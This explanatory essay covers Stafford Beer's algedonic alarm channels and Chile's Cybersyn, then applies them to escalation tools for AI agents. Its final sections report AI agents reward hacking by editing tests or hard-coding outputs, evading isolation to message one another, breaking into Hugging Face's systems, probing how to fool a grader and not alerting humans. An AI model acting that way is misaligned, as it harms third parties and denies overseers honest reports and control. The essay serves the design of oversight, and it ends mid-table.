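# Algedonic alarm channels that bypass layers of oversight

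## The alarm channel in Stafford Beer's model of organisations

An algedonic channel carries a signal of pain or pleasure from the people or machines that do an organisation's work to those with final authority over it, without needing the consent of the managers in between. The recipient learns that something is going badly or well, but not why. "Algedonic" comes from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. Stafford Beer, a British management theorist and consultant, included such a channel in his Viable System Model, which describes the five functions that any organisation or organism needs to survive on its own. Between 1971 and 1973 he tried to build an algedonic channel for Chile's nationalised industries.

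Organisations that run AI agents (AI systems that complete tasks by taking a series of actions with tools) face a version of the problem Beer had in mind. Agents produce more activity than anyone can review. Monitoring software condenses it, team leaders condense it again, and the people who could order a halt see a page of figures. One remedy is an escalation channel, which is any sanctioned route for a human or AI worker to report a problem to an authority outside the immediate task. An algedonic channel is an escalation channel that carries very little content and that no manager along the way can block.

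A hypothetical payroll bureau has thirty staff and forty AI agents. One team pays clients' employees, another handles invoices, and another prepares tax returns. An operations manager oversees all three teams, and two owners make the final decisions.

### Variety and the five Systems

Beer's field was cybernetics, which he defined as the science of effective organisation. Its measure of complexity is variety, the number of distinguishable states a system can be in. Variety grows very fast as a system gains parts. If each of the bureau's forty agents is either working properly or failing, together they have 2⁴⁰ possible states, a little over a trillion.

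The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out what this means for anyone trying to keep a system under control, and Beer (1989), in *The Viable System Model*, retells the derivation. Suppose that a payroll run can go wrong in twelve ways, and that two different faults, met with the same response, always turn out differently. A supervisor with a single response can only watch twelve faults become twelve outcomes. With two responses to choose between, the supervisor can at best bring the outcomes down to six, and with three, to four. In general:

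number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

This is Ashby's law of requisite variety, which Beer shortened to "Only variety can destroy variety." A manager who faces more variety than they can match must reduce the variety that reaches them, increase the variety of their own responses, or do both. Most of the reduction comes from reports. If the bureau's owners read each morning that 38 of the 40 agents are working, they get a figure they can take in at a glance, with 41 possible values instead of a trillion. They cannot tell from it whether the other two agents are mislabelling invoices or paying wages into strangers' accounts.

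The five Systems of Beer's model are the functions that keep this variety under control. System One is operations, the work the organisation exists to do, which here is done by the three teams. System Two is coordination, which stops the operating units from getting in each other's way. In *The Falcondale Collection*, a transcript of his talks, Beer gives the example of a school timetable, which no teacher resents as an order because everyone can see what would happen without it. The bureau has a shared calendar that keeps two teams from locking the same client's records. System Three is day-to-day control, which divides staff, money and computing among the teams according to the needs of the whole bureau. System Four is intelligence about the outside and the future, such as changes in tax law or a rival's prices. System Five is policy and identity, which covers what kind of bureau this is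 and how it divides its effort between present work and preparing for change.

In *Diagnosing the System*, a handbook dating from 1985, Beer (2022) warns that the boxes in his charts are functions, not levels in a chain of command, and that senior managers all have some part in Systems Three, Four and Five. In a firm as small as the bureau, one of the owners may well spend half the week doing System Three work.

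In Beer's model, viable systems contain other viable systems. The payroll team is itself one, with its own operations, coordination, control, outlook and policy, however rudimentary, and the bureau may in turn belong to a franchise of similar bureaus. Each layer is a level (Beer's term is "level of recursion"). An alarm may therefore have to get past Systems Three and Four within one level, or get from one level to the next, and Beer's designs treat the two differently.

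### What "algedonic" means

The glossary of *Brain of the Firm* (1972, enlarged in 1981), Beer's main account of the model, defines "algedonic" as "pertaining to regulation in a non-analytic mode". Beer gives the example of teaching people a task through reward and punishment alone, without explaining how or why to do it. He believed for twenty years that he had invented the word, but then found that it dated from 1894.

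An algedonic loop is a circuit that regulates in this way. According to the glossary, it can override an analytic one. For example, acute discomfort may stop a person from finishing a task they understand perfectly well and want to finish. A fail-safe device may switch off a whole plant because a critical variable has passed its limit, "without knowing why it has happened".

The device in that last example has no model of how the plant works, so it responds just as well to a fault that no engineer foresaw. It will also shut the plant down over a broken gauge. Every algedonic arrangement gives up explanation in exchange for speed and coverage of the unexpected, so someone has to explain the alarm afterwards.

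Beer's definition of "algedonic" covers more than alarms. It includes rewards as well as punishments, signals that travel down as well as up, and feedback loops with no human in them. It also covered proposed meters on which Chilean citizens could show how content they were without giving reasons. The part relevant to designing an alarm channel is a signal that carries no analysis and travels upwards to a person who can act.

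### The argument for a second route

Beer's case for a separate channel in *Brain of the Firm* starts with the problem of overload. The top of an organisation cannot take in everything that happens below it, just as a brain cannot take in every signal from the body. By the figures he cites, sense receptors fire at most 100 to 200 times a second and nerves can carry 300 to 400 pulses a second, so the nerves have spare capacity. But an animal whose whole nervous system responded to every touch could do nothing else, so the nervous system damps some signals and passes on others at each switching point. Beer thinks the switching points in management do the same, and may well extinguish more signals than they pass on.

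System Three does much of the damping. Beer describes it as "wholly alert downwards", because it has to look after all the operating units, but its upward controls are "essentially inhibitors". Otherwise, news of the big toe would swamp the centres that deal with policy. Beer considers this filtering part of System Three's job, but he thinks that System Three tends to overdo it, and that the usual result of delegation is "ignorance and complacency at the top".

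Inhibition by rule will sometimes stop a message that mattered. Beer explains how this happens. System Three exists to keep the organisation's internal affairs in balance, so its reports upwards are about how well it is doing that. Once it has dealt with a particular event, it reports only that all is in balance.

In the payroll bureau, a warning can be lost without anyone meaning to hide it. Two agents start paying wages into the wrong accounts. The team leader takes them off the job and gives their work to two others, and the wages go out on time. The operations manager sees that the deadline was met and that no other team lost staff. The owners receive an accurate summary, with 95 per cent of agents in service and every deadline met, but they don't learn that the firm has paid wages to the wrong people. The cause here is filtering, the loss or softening of a warning as people summarise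 it on its way up. Suppression, where somebody blocks the warning on purpose, is a further danger, but Beer's argument for a second route holds even if every manager is honest.

Beer modelled that route on the ascending reticular formation, a network in the brain stem involved in waking and attention. Side branches from the main sensory nerves run into it, so information that the main filters have discarded can still reach the higher centres and rouse them. The equivalent in the bureau would be a single fact, that money has gone to an account not on the client's list. The payment software would send this alert separately at the same moment as the ordinary log entry, so it would already be on its way whatever the team leader and the operations manager did with the log.

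Beer's discussion of drugs suggests a reason not to simply make System Three less inhibited. Alcohol excites people at first because it depresses the systems that inhibit them, and drugs that excite the nervous system beyond a certain point cause tremors and then convulsions. A general loosening would let everything through, but a second route can be kept narrow. A signal with only two values takes up almost none of the recipient's attention, so it can bypass the condensers without bringing back the overload they were there to prevent, as long as there are few such signals.

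A harder objection is that the second route needs a filter too. Beer gives it two, one at System Three and one at System Four, and a filter on the alarm line can make mistakes like any other. The benefit of a second route depends on whether the two routes make the same mistakes. Suppose ordinary reports miss one serious problem in five and the alarm line misses one in ten. If they fail for unrelated reasons, both will miss only one in fifty. If the operations manager decides what counts as serious on both routes, the combined figure may be as bad as one in ten, and the alarm line has added little that a better report would not have. Beer saw something of this in the brain, where arousal signals reach the cortex from several directions after different systems have filtered them. He took it as evidence for judging claims on management's attention by more than one criterion. For a designer,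 probably the most useful lesson of the comparison is that the person who writes the alarm criteria should not also write the summary.

### What the comparison with the brain supports

Beer disliked hearing his model called an analogy. In the 1989 text, he claims that one can describe a brain and a firm rigorously enough to find relations that hold in both, much as one law covers Newton's apple and the weights Galileo supposedly dropped at Pisa. He also accepted that no one can prove a model and that one can only keep testing it against new cases to see whether it fails.

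The record of such trials is thin. Beer lists uses of the model in a bakery, in steel, insurance and health services, and in several governments, and notes that these were paid consultancies, which clients do not buy lightly. In the same note, he disclaims any "success" in the form of massive change and admits that nobody had kept a systematic archive. A list of places where consultants found that the model fitted does not test the model, because it could not have shown the model to be wrong.

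The neurophysiology is also looser than the diagrams suggest. In *Brain of the Firm* Beer concedes that physiologists would object to how he conflates three mechanisms: the nerves for pain and pleasure, the chemistry of excitation and inhibition between nerve cells, and the controls of sleep and waking. He replies that he wants the logic of the result, not the body's way of getting it. That is reasonable, but it means that the comparison with the brain supports the alarm channel less than the anatomical names imply.

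The brain shows that heavy inhibition and reliable arousal can exist in one system if they run on separate lines. It cannot show whether a given firm needs a separate alarm line, where to set the threshold, or whether people will use the line, since they, unlike nerve fibres, have careers to protect.

The argument from inhibition does not depend on the analogy with the brain, because an organisation can check its premises for itself. The premises are that those at the top see condensed reports and that a serious event could vanish from those reports without anyone breaking a rule. If both are true, a second route to the top is useful. Its value depends on how often such events happen and how many false alarms come with them, and Beer's theory gives no numbers for either.

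### What the channel bypasses

The route of the algedonic channel varies between Beer's own texts, which only partly support the description people often give of it as a hotline from the shop floor to the boss.

In the brain version of Beer's model, the signal bypasses System Three's inhibition, but System Four, which Beer calls "the biggest switch", still has to switch it. The signal may or may not wake the cortex, since Beer writes that arousal information reaches the cortex "if at all" through System Four's mediation.

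In the Chilean design, known as Project Cybersyn, a unit had an agreed recovery time to fix its own problem before the alarm passed to the next level. If a plant failed to fix a problem in that time, the signal went to the enterprise, then to the industrial sector, then to the branch of industry, and in principle to the minister. Beer wrote that it would be "a disgrace" for a signal to get that far, since every level below would have failed. Signals passed between levels automatically, so a unit that was "too cocksure, or too lazy, or too corrupt" to mention its trouble could not keep them back.

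The version of the channel in Beer's handbook *Diagnosing the System* comes closest to the hotline. By then Beer had rederived the model from first principles in *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979) and no longer relied on anatomy. On the handbook's summary chart, the word "algedonic" stands beside System Five, at the head of a line that runs up from System One without passing through Three or Four. Beer's intended uses for it range from telephoning the boss because the roof has fallen in to a four-minute missile warning. The handbook also counts six vertical channels through which management absorbs the variety of operations: coordination, audit, two channels of command, the direct dealings between units, and their links through the environment. Some summaries of the model include the algedonic line among the six. Beer doesn't count it as one of them, which makes sense because its purpose is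 to interrupt management.

The stepwise and direct routes suit different problems. Beer said in his talks that decisions should be made at the lowest level that has the information to make them, and that the whole should restrict its parts only as much as it must to stay coherent. An alarm that gives each level a turn to respond is consistent with this. If a payroll agent stalls, the team should have a chance to fix it before anyone alerts the owners. The direct route suits emergencies such as a collapsed roof, when there is no time to give each level a turn.

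In all these versions, "bypass" is best understood as removing the middle layers' power to stop the signal. They can still receive the information. In Chile, the lower levels knew of the trouble before anyone above them did. The payroll team leader can receive the alarm first, begin repairs and attach a comment, and the channel still bypasses the team leader as long as the signal moves on without permission.

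One way to test a real channel is to ask, for each person and piece of software between sender and recipient, what happens to the signal if that person or program rejects it, and what happens if they do nothing. The second question reveals more vetoes, since a manager who hasn't yet forwarded an alarm has blocked it as surely as one who refused. By this test, Beer's brain version is only a partial bypass, because it removes System Three's veto but leaves System Four with one. A designer who copies it should know who in the organisation holds that remaining veto.

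An organisation chart can't show whether an alarm really bypasses anyone, because the Systems are functions and one person may hold several. If the bureau's senior owner also runs operations, as owners who have come up through operations tend to do, an alarm addressed to System Five goes to the person whose filtering it was meant to avoid, even though the chart shows a direct line.

### Routine reports, audits, emergency stops and whistleblowing

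Organisations may mistake several familiar arrangements for an algedonic channel. The routine report, such as the bureau's monthly summary, resembles one least. It arrives on a schedule, passes through the managers whose work it describes, and offers an analysis. Marking some lines in red improves the report, but the same managers still decide which lines go in.

In Beer's notation, an audit belongs to a channel called Three Star, which he describes as sporadic and high in variety. For example, the operations manager might pick fifty payslips at random and trace each one to a bank account. Management starts an audit and gets a great deal of detail from it, whereas an alarm starts with the work and carries almost none. Audits can also find problems that nobody thought to set an alarm for. But the findings of the payslip audit go to the operations manager, then reach the owners through the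 same summary as everything else.

An emergency stop acts on the work directly. For example, the bureau's payment software might halt itself when a day's total reaches twice the usual figure. Under Beer's glossary this is an algedonic loop, closely related to the fail-safe device in the plant, but it has no recipient and requires no decision from anyone. It suits work that has a safe state to fall back on. Stopping all payments on payday would leave clients' employees without their wages, so an alarm that lets the owners decide may do less harm in that case. A firm can also wire the stop to sound the alarm.

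The algedonic channel runs inside the firm, which approves its use in advance, whereas public whistleblowing takes information outside, usually without the firm's approval. A clerk who takes bank records to a newspaper brings evidence and an explanation, but a clerk who uses the algedonic channel need not prove anything or even know what has gone wrong. The channel depends entirely on the owners who receive the alarm. If they are diverting the money themselves, the clerk needs the newspaper or a regulator, because bypassing the middle layers gives no protection against the owners.

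## Setting automatic triggers and time limits

Beer designed alarms for Chile's nationalised industries that did not depend on anyone deciding to raise them. Each plant would send a few figures a day to a computer in Santiago, where a program would search them for signs of trouble. Any warning that the plant failed to deal with in time would automatically move up a level. Beer drew up the plan on a ten-day visit in November 1971 and promised a first working version by 1 March 1972.

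### From flow chart to index

Teams of operational researchers, who apply scientific methods to practical decisions, began by drawing each plant as a flow chart. Larger boxes meant that a process handled more material, and thicker lines meant that more material passed between processes. The charts helped the teams find what to measure, such as stocks of raw material, stocks of finished goods and possible bottlenecks. Beer also wanted a measure of social unease and settled for absenteeism, comparing the number of employees on the payroll with the number who turned up. He found that ten or a dozen indices were enough for a plant. Medina (2005), in *The State Machine*, a history of computing in Chile, puts the number at five to seven.

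Tonnes of cement and metres of cloth have no common unit, so Beer turned every figure into a ratio, using three levels of achievement:

- Actuality is what the unit is doing now, with its existing resources and under its existing constraints.
- Capability is what it could do now, with the same resources and constraints, if it really worked at it.
- Potentiality is what it ought to be doing by developing its resources and removing constraints, within the bounds of what people already know to be feasible.

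The researchers agreed values for capability and potentiality with the plant's management, which by then was usually a workers' committee. The computer stored them, and the plant sent in the actual figure each day. Three ratios follow:

productivity = actuality ÷ capability

latency = capability ÷ potentiality

performance = actuality ÷ potentiality = productivity × latency

Suppose the payroll bureau's invoice team processes 600 invoices a day. It could process 800 with its present staff and agents, and 1,000 if someone replaced an old database. Its productivity is 600/800, or 0.75, its latency is 800/1,000, or 0.8, and its performance is 600/1,000, or 0.6. For a quantity where less is better, such as hours per job, each fraction is inverted so that full achievement is always 1.

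Beer wanted three ratios because a single one can improve when a firm is damaged. If a new team leader dismisses the two clerks who understand difficult invoices, the team's capability might drop to 640 a day while its output stays at 600 for the time being. Productivity then rises from 0.75 to 0.94, latency falls from 0.8 to 0.64, and performance stays the same. Beer had such a manager in mind, an "irresponsible cost-cutter" whose reputation grows because the accounts do not record the lost capability. A trigger based on productivity alone would register the dismissals as an improvement.

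The ratios are reliable only if the estimates behind them are honest. A team that wants to avoid scrutiny can understate its capability, which makes the same work look better and a drop in output less likely to cross a fixed limit. An outside researcher who has drawn the flow chart might notice this, but a manager who has only the ratios is much less likely to.

### Telling a blip from a lasting change

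A suite of programs called Cyberstride was to process the daily figures. It checked whether each new figure was plausible by comparing it with a sample of about sixty earlier ones, calculated the ratios, corrected for the skew that ratios tend to have, and then looked for signs of change. Early on, the team abandoned the mathematics it had chosen for this last step. One of the programmers had found a December 1971 paper on forecasting by P. J. Harrison and C. F. Stevens, and Beer stayed up all night reading it.

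Harrison and Stevens's Bayesian method assigns probabilities to several explanations of the figures and updates those probabilities with each new reading. A low reading might be ordinary variation, a one-off dip, a step down to a new level, or the start of a downward trend.

A simplified example without slopes shows how the probabilities change. The invoice team's productivity usually averages 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.04, and blips are three times as common as steps. On Monday the figure is 0.68, too low for ordinary variation. A blip and a step explain it equally well, so the probability of a step stays at 25 per cent. On Tuesday the figure is 0.72. That is two standard deviations below the 0.80 expected after a blip but only one above the 0.68 expected after a step, so the probability of a step rises to about 60 per cent. Wednesday's figure of 0.70 raises it to 97 per cent.

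An alarm set to sound at 50 per cent certainty would have gone off on Tuesday, and one set at 90 per cent on Wednesday. Greater certainty requires more readings, and when readings are daily, each one adds a day before anyone hears of the fault. Beer liked the method partly because it becomes more sensitive once it detects signs of change, which shortens the wait. But it was laborious to run, because every series needed its own tuning. In May 1972 the team took a week to get through eight series, though by July it was processing thirty indices routinely.

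A filter that looks for change misses poor performance that stays steady. Once the invoice team has spent a month at 0.70, the program treats 0.70 as normal and stops raising alerts. It will also never flag a team that was already doing badly when measurement began. A fixed limit covers both cases, so a good trigger needs a test for change and a limit that does not adapt.

### Recovery times

The first warning was meant to go to the plant alone. If the recovery time ran out, the plant's own index went up to the enterprise. In the ordinary reports, each level combined the figures from the level below, so one plant's trouble could disappear in the measures the enterprise saw. Beer described the alarm as the only case in which a figure reached the next level without being combined with others.

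The automatic step was meant for units that would not ask for help. It also has an advantage that Beer did not stress. When every expired timer triggers a signal, a signal does not mean that a particular manager has admitted failure, and nobody has to weigh the embarrassment against the risk.

Beer saw that the timer was also where the system "could become oppressive". An enterprise that allowed its plants ten minutes for everything would in effect be running them. The research teams therefore had to set a recovery time for each index with the help and agreement of the workers' committee. Beer thought people would readily accept automatic notice of their difficulties as long as they controlled the terms. Consulting the workers is also practical, since the people who run a furnace know how long it takes to relight. But a unit that sets its own timers may ask for too much time, and the level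 above needs some basis for refusing.

Beer left the choice of remedy to the plant, and the signal stopped only if the index came back within limits. This rule is worth copying exactly, because many alarm systems let a recipient stop the escalation timer just by acknowledging the alarm, so a busy or evasive manager can hold a signal indefinitely.

### What Chile built and used

Accounts differ on how much of this ran. Beer writes in one chapter that by October 1972 the system covered some 70 per cent of the socialised industrial economy, or about 400 enterprises. In the next chapter he puts it at roughly 60 per cent of enterprises and adds that many of the series had not yet been calibrated. Medina, using President Allende's message to Congress, gives 26.7 per cent of nationalised industries by May 1973, or just over a hundred. The state held 420 firms wholly or in part by the time of the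 coup that September, so Beer's 400 would have been nearly all of them. He may have been counting every enterprise that the telex network reached, while the official figure, which is the relevant one for judging the alarm, may have included only those with working indices.

The data were also late. Medina reports that processing took two or three days, so the team eventually moved the work to another computer. Getting managers to send figures daily was, by Medina's account, even more frustrating. An engineer who modelled textile mills wrote to Beer in April 1973 that he had not seen a single manager "really motivated by the central concept". With delays like these, a recovery time of a few hours would have run out before anyone saw the first warning. In *Project Cybersyn*, a sceptical set of notes, Cosma Shalizi (2022) concludes that the filter failed at its main purpose of catching problems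 early.

The plants also seem to have lost their private period for fixing problems. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that his office sent its results to the telex room of the state development corporation without notifying the plant managers. Shalizi, citing Medina's later book, says that staff alerted the enterprise, the telex room and the project's director at the same time. The accounts disagree about whether the plant was notified at all, but neither says it was notified first. The recovery period was a rule about who could see what, and the technical system did not enforce it.

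There is no known case of an automatic signal going from a plant up to a minister and leading to a decision. Vicente Poblete, who ran the Yarur textile mill, one of the first factories that the project linked to the network, did not recall the computer system when Medina interviewed him in 2003. This is weak further evidence, since he was an old man by then and had spent two years in one of the dictatorship's prison camps, but a manager might remember regular alarms.

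Ministers did use the telex network. In October 1972 truck owners and shopkeepers went on strike to try to bring down the government, and an emergency centre received about 2,000 messages a day. Medina writes in *Project Cybersyn*, an excerpt from her 2011 book, that the network helped officials send fuel and raw materials where they were most needed, keep track of their trucks and find out which roads were open. Beer says that two senior members of the team organised a system for sorting the messages into algedonic ones, which called for instant decisions, and the rest, which went into a general picture of the situation. This system, which relied on people reading telexes, was probably the nearest Chile came to a working algedonic channel.

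Beer quotes a senior minister who said the government would have fallen on the night of 17 October without these tools. Shalizi points out that the strike ended in a political settlement, with generals joining the cabinet, and credits the network with giving the government time and a better bargaining position.

Edwards (2026), in *Networked Information and Industrial Output*, looked for an effect on production. The strike cut industrial output by about 9 per cent, and Edwards used monthly data and an economic model to predict how hard it should have hit each of twenty sectors. The four sectors the government prioritised did better than predicted, by an average of 17 index points. But when Edwards assigned the priority label at random, about one assignment in ten produced a gap between priority and other sectors that was at least as large. The benefit was also concentrated in sectors with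 state ownership, simple supply chains and military help with distribution, any of which could explain it. Food and beverages, where coordination mattered most, gained no measurable protection. At best, this is modest evidence that a fast message network run by people helps in a crisis. The filter and the timers seem to have played no part, so the study provides no evidence for them.

Jacobin's *The Misadventures of Cybersyn* (2024) calls the whole project "a masterful branding effort". That is unfair to the telex network but nearly accurate for the automatic alarm. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) makes a more useful case for remembering Cybersyn, as a design that combined distributed data collection, selective escalation and human decisions. Designers can use the same logic, but they cannot cite Chile as proof that it works.

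### Timers for a fleet of AI agents

A firm that runs AI agents does not have Chile's difficulty in getting data, because its software can log each action as it happens. The timers therefore become the main source of delay.

Suppose the payroll bureau adopts Beer's scheme. The software that supervises the agents has 30 minutes to clear a fault, for instance by restarting an agent. The alarm then passes to the team leader, who has 2 hours, and after that to the operations manager, who has 6. Each of these times sounds reasonable, but if nobody solves the problem, the owners hear of it only after 8.5 hours. Agents taking 600 actions an hour will have taken 5,100 by then, and if one action in a hundred sends money to a wrong account, the bureau will have made 51 wrong payments.

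To see when timers are acceptable, let *T* be the sum of the recovery times, *r* the harm done per hour, and *H* the most harm the owners would accept before hearing of it. The harm done by the time the signal reaches them is *r* × *T*, so the scheme works only if:

*T* ≤ *H* ÷ *r*

The right-hand side is the time the harm takes to become unacceptable. Timed escalation therefore works only for harms that take longer than the timers to become unacceptable. Faster ones need an immediate trigger that goes straight to the top. If the bureau's owners would tolerate ten wrong payments, and the agents make six an hour, the limit is 1 hour 40 minutes. Timers that add up to 8.5 hours are too slow for this fault, though they may work well for a slow rise in unanswered client emails.

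Some time also passes before the first timer starts and after the last one ends. If *D* is the delay in measuring and detecting the fault and *R* is the time the owners need to respond, the full condition is:

*D* + *T* + *R* ≤ *H* ÷ *r*

In Chile, *D* alone was two or three days. If the bureau needs 10 minutes to detect wrong payments and the owners need 30 minutes to act, an hour is left for everyone in between. That might be split into 10 minutes for the software, 20 for the team leader and 30 for the operations manager. The level above can also use this calculation to refuse a timer that is too long. Although the unit knows how long a repair takes, the total time allowed must be based on the harm.

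If an hour is too short for people to do anything useful, the bureau can slow the harm down. If the first alert automatically cuts the agents from 600 actions an hour to 60, they will take 510 actions over 8.5 hours and make about five wrong payments, which makes the original timers acceptable. Software agents can often run at a tenth of their speed while a committee looks into a fault, which Chilean plants could not easily have done. This may be the most useful difference between the two cases.

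For irreversible harm, *H* is close to zero, and even an instant alarm arrives too late. The payment software should then hold any transfer to an unknown account and alert the owners at the same time. Because immediate triggers give lower levels no chance to filter out false alarms, they should cover only a short list of conditions.

A timer that resets at each recovery can also miss repeated failures. If an agent repeatedly fails for 25 minutes and then works for 5, a 30-minute timer never expires, even though the agent is failing for more than 7 of every 8.5 hours. This can happen by accident, when software keeps restarting a faulty agent, or deliberately, when a team leader has noticed that restarts keep the alarm quiet. An alarm based on the total minutes outside the limits over a whole day would catch these failures.

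### Alarms for unexpected success

Beer's algedonic signals covered pleasure as well as pain, and a filter that can detect a step down can also detect a step up. Good news can warrant an alarm, though most organisations would not think to send one. A team that has found a better method may not realise that others could use it, or the news may be false.

Beer defines productivity as a unit's actual output divided by its capability, the most it could do at present, so productivity should never exceed 1. If it does, either someone set the capability too low or the figure for actual output is wrong.

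With AI agents, a sudden improvement can be a sign of reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success, such as a test, without doing the task it was meant to measure. Suppose the bureau's tax agents have to make each client's accounts balance before they prepare a return, and 82 per cent balance at the first attempt. One day the figure jumps to 99 per cent. An update may have made the agents better at matching receipts, or they may have begun to post any difference to a suspense account, a holding place for unexplained sums, so that the books balance whether or not the entries are right. The index is the same either way, and a trigger set only for falls would not go off even if the bureau were filing false returns.

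The rules for bad news need some changes when an alarm reports a success. A failure alarm clears when the index returns to its usual range, but applying that rule to a success would put pressure on the team to undo a real improvement. A success alarm should clear when someone outside the team has explained the rise by examining the work itself, for example by tracing twenty of the balanced accounts back to their receipts. The team shouldn't do this check because it has an incentive to accept the good news. For the same reason, there is less need to tell the team first, and the signal can go to the operations manager at once.

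### What a trigger cannot see

The October 1972 strike hit a part of the economy that the designers had not modelled. They had divided the economy according to what the state owned, and had treated distribution as a link between industry and its customers. A plant's indices could show that its raw materials were running low, but no index covered the privately owned trucks or the shops. Beer recognised only after the strike that he had treated two levels as one, and he drew a new model that placed commerce and local communities beside industry.

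Three months later the same thing happened to the project itself. A British newspaper ran an article under the headline "Chile run by computer", which set the tone for hostile coverage elsewhere. Beer regarded the effects of the leak as an algedonic signal and the team's neglect of that signal as its "cardinal error". He gave several reasons for the neglect, among them that the team, which had spent more than a year designing alarms for factories, had built nothing to handle such signals outside the industrial system.

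A trigger may also monitor the right quantity but receive the wrong number. Beer's automatic step guarded against managers who kept quiet, but it worked only on figures that had reached the computer, and the plants supplied those figures. A manager too lazy or corrupt to report a problem could also send the number late or falsify it. Shalizi lists three motives for fudging: to hide a problem, to exaggerate distress, or to win easier targets. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* likewise includes strategic distortion of data among the objections to computerized economic planning that faster machines do not resolve.

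The payroll bureau can reduce this risk by taking its readings from a source the agents cannot write to. The bank's payment records are better evidence of where money went than an agent's log of the payments it intended to make. A missing reading should count as a bad one, so that an agent or a team cannot silence the alarm by sending nothing.

Beer's plan let any plant add an index of its own to catch faults that the researchers had not thought of. The plant did not have to tell anyone outside what the index measured, and the computer would monitor it along with the others. A team worried about a worn machine or an unreliable supplier could set its own alarm without justifying it. This uses local knowledge that outside researchers lack, and a firm could let its team leaders do the same for their agents with very little effort. But an added index works only for trouble that someone has foreseen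 and can express as a number. When a clerk or an AI agent comes across a problem that no index covers, the owners will hear of it only if that clerk or agent chooses to report it.

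## Giving AI agents a way to report

AI agents often notice faults that no index covers and then fail to report them. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) recorded 1,800 attempts by eight models to solve programming problems with faulty tests. In 797 of them, the model complained about the tests in its reasoning or code comments. Only 213 of the submitted answers mentioned such a concern, although nothing prevented a model from adding a sentence to its answer. To hear of these faults, a firm has to give its agents somewhere to report them and a reason to do so.

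### Impossible tasks with no way out

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on 898 hacking exercises. In each one, an agent had to break into software through a specific weakness and retrieve a code called a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of them, and some were probably impossible. OpenAI describes these as difficult tasks "without a safe exit".

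About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to leave each other messages. About 700 of them later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Ninety-three per cent of the exercises the agents discussed were among the 198 unsolved ones.

Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that had thought of alerting a human. They found between three and six, none of which did so. One had come across exposed credentials and reasoned that reporting them was not its task. Another wrote, "We can notify? No user." Some agents posted their concerns on the message board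 instead. One of them called for urgent containment after seeing a private key in a log, but its message went to the agents causing the trouble.

A working channel could have given OpenAI almost a week's warning, since the transcripts run to 13 July and the company's own security alert came on 19 July. Three reports would have been enough, so the channel could have worked even if only one agent in several hundred had used it.

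A report might also have cleared up a misunderstanding. Most of the agents had already worked out the right flag from published code, but they expected the grader to check how they had obtained it. Much of the break-in was an attempt to learn how to fool that check, which OpenAI's grader did not perform. Gomez points out that if the agents had reported this belief, a person could have corrected it.

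None of this proves that a channel would have prevented the attack. Agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task and carried on. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI also found that probing of off-limits systems had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had reinforced this behavior. The evidence for why agents kept quiet is weaker than the evidence for the count, because Wijk and colleagues took the reasons from an AI model's summary of the transcripts, and they had caught the same model making errors elsewhere in the investigation.

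Staff also missed a warning. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know about the board or understand its significance. The security team rebuilt the storage system that had held the messages, and the tests resumed.

### What the agent needs

An agent can act only through the tools its operator provides, so the operator has to provide the channel as a tool. A note in the finished work is a poor substitute because the work may go straight to another program. If the payroll bureau's tax agents send their returns to filing software that ignores comments, nobody will see a comment about missing receipts.

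The agent's instructions should specify when to use the tool, in terms it can apply to its task. The bureau might list records that contradict each other, a check that rejects work the agent has verified, a job that needs access the agent does not have, and signs that another agent is breaking the rules. If the instructions only say "Report anything serious", the agent has to guess what the owners consider serious.

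The report also needs a recipient outside the task. A supervising agent under pressure to finish on time might soften the report or order another attempt. In the OpenAI case, only the other agents were easy to reach.

Finally, the agent needs an acceptable way to stop. If its instructions are to keep working until every test passes, stopping to report counts as failure. The prompt that worked best for Gomez told agents that escalating a task did not count as failing to complete it, and the tool responded to each report with a message that no further attempts were necessary. The rest of the software also has to leave the task stopped. Many systems automatically give a failed job to a new agent. If the bureau's scheduler did this with an impossible tax return, it would keep assigning the return to new agents until one falsified the figures.

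The tool should send the algedonic signal as soon as the agent calls it, even if every field is blank. The bureau can still get an explanation afterward. In Gomez's experiment, the tool refused any report whose category was not on its list. That did no harm there, but in a live channel the same check could block an alarm.

The explanation should let someone who has never seen the task take over. A tax agent might write:

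- **What it attempted:** matched the client's March receipts to the bank feed, three times.
- **The problem:** the feed has no entries for 9 to 15 March, so the accounts cannot balance.
- **The evidence:** the name of the feed file, its last line before the gap and its first line after it, and the closing balance on the client's bank statement.
- **The present state:** no return filed, nothing posted to the suspense account, and a filing deadline of 5 p.m. on Friday.

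The current state of the work is easy to leave out of a report, but the person responding needs it first. If a payment agent stops halfway through a run, whoever restarts it must know which employees it has already paid. Gomez's form had fields for the type of issue, an assessment, the approaches tried and a recommendation, but not for the state of the work.

Even so, the form produced useful reports. In one run, Claude Fable 5 was working on a number problem that had many correct answers, but the test accepted only one stored answer. In its report, the model explained the mismatch and noted that part of the stored answer was just the date of the programming contest. It also described checking its method on every number up to 2,000 and proposed a test that would accept any valid answer. Its private reasoning contained the same diagnosis, but the report gave the evidence and a fix in a form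 that a person could act on.

### An experiment with eight models

Gomez took nine problems from a programming benchmark whose tests rejected some correct answers or contained wrong data. An agent can pass such tests by writing the expected outputs into its program or by editing the test files, and Gomez counted either as reward hacking. Eight models from five developers each tried every problem five times under each of five conditions, for 360 runs per condition.

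One group of agents had a reporting tool. A second had a written policy in their working folder that listed forbidden shortcuts. A third had both, and a fourth had only a brief instruction in the prompt to avoid reward hacking. Gomez calls this instruction a single sentence, but it was four sentences long.

| Condition | Runs with reward hacking | Runs with a report | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
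| No measures | 23.6% | – | 50.6% |
| Brief instruction | 16.9% | – | 50.3% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 16.4% | 53.6% |
| Written policy | 9.7% | – | 53.1% |
| Tool and policy | 5.3% | 26.4% | 52.5% |

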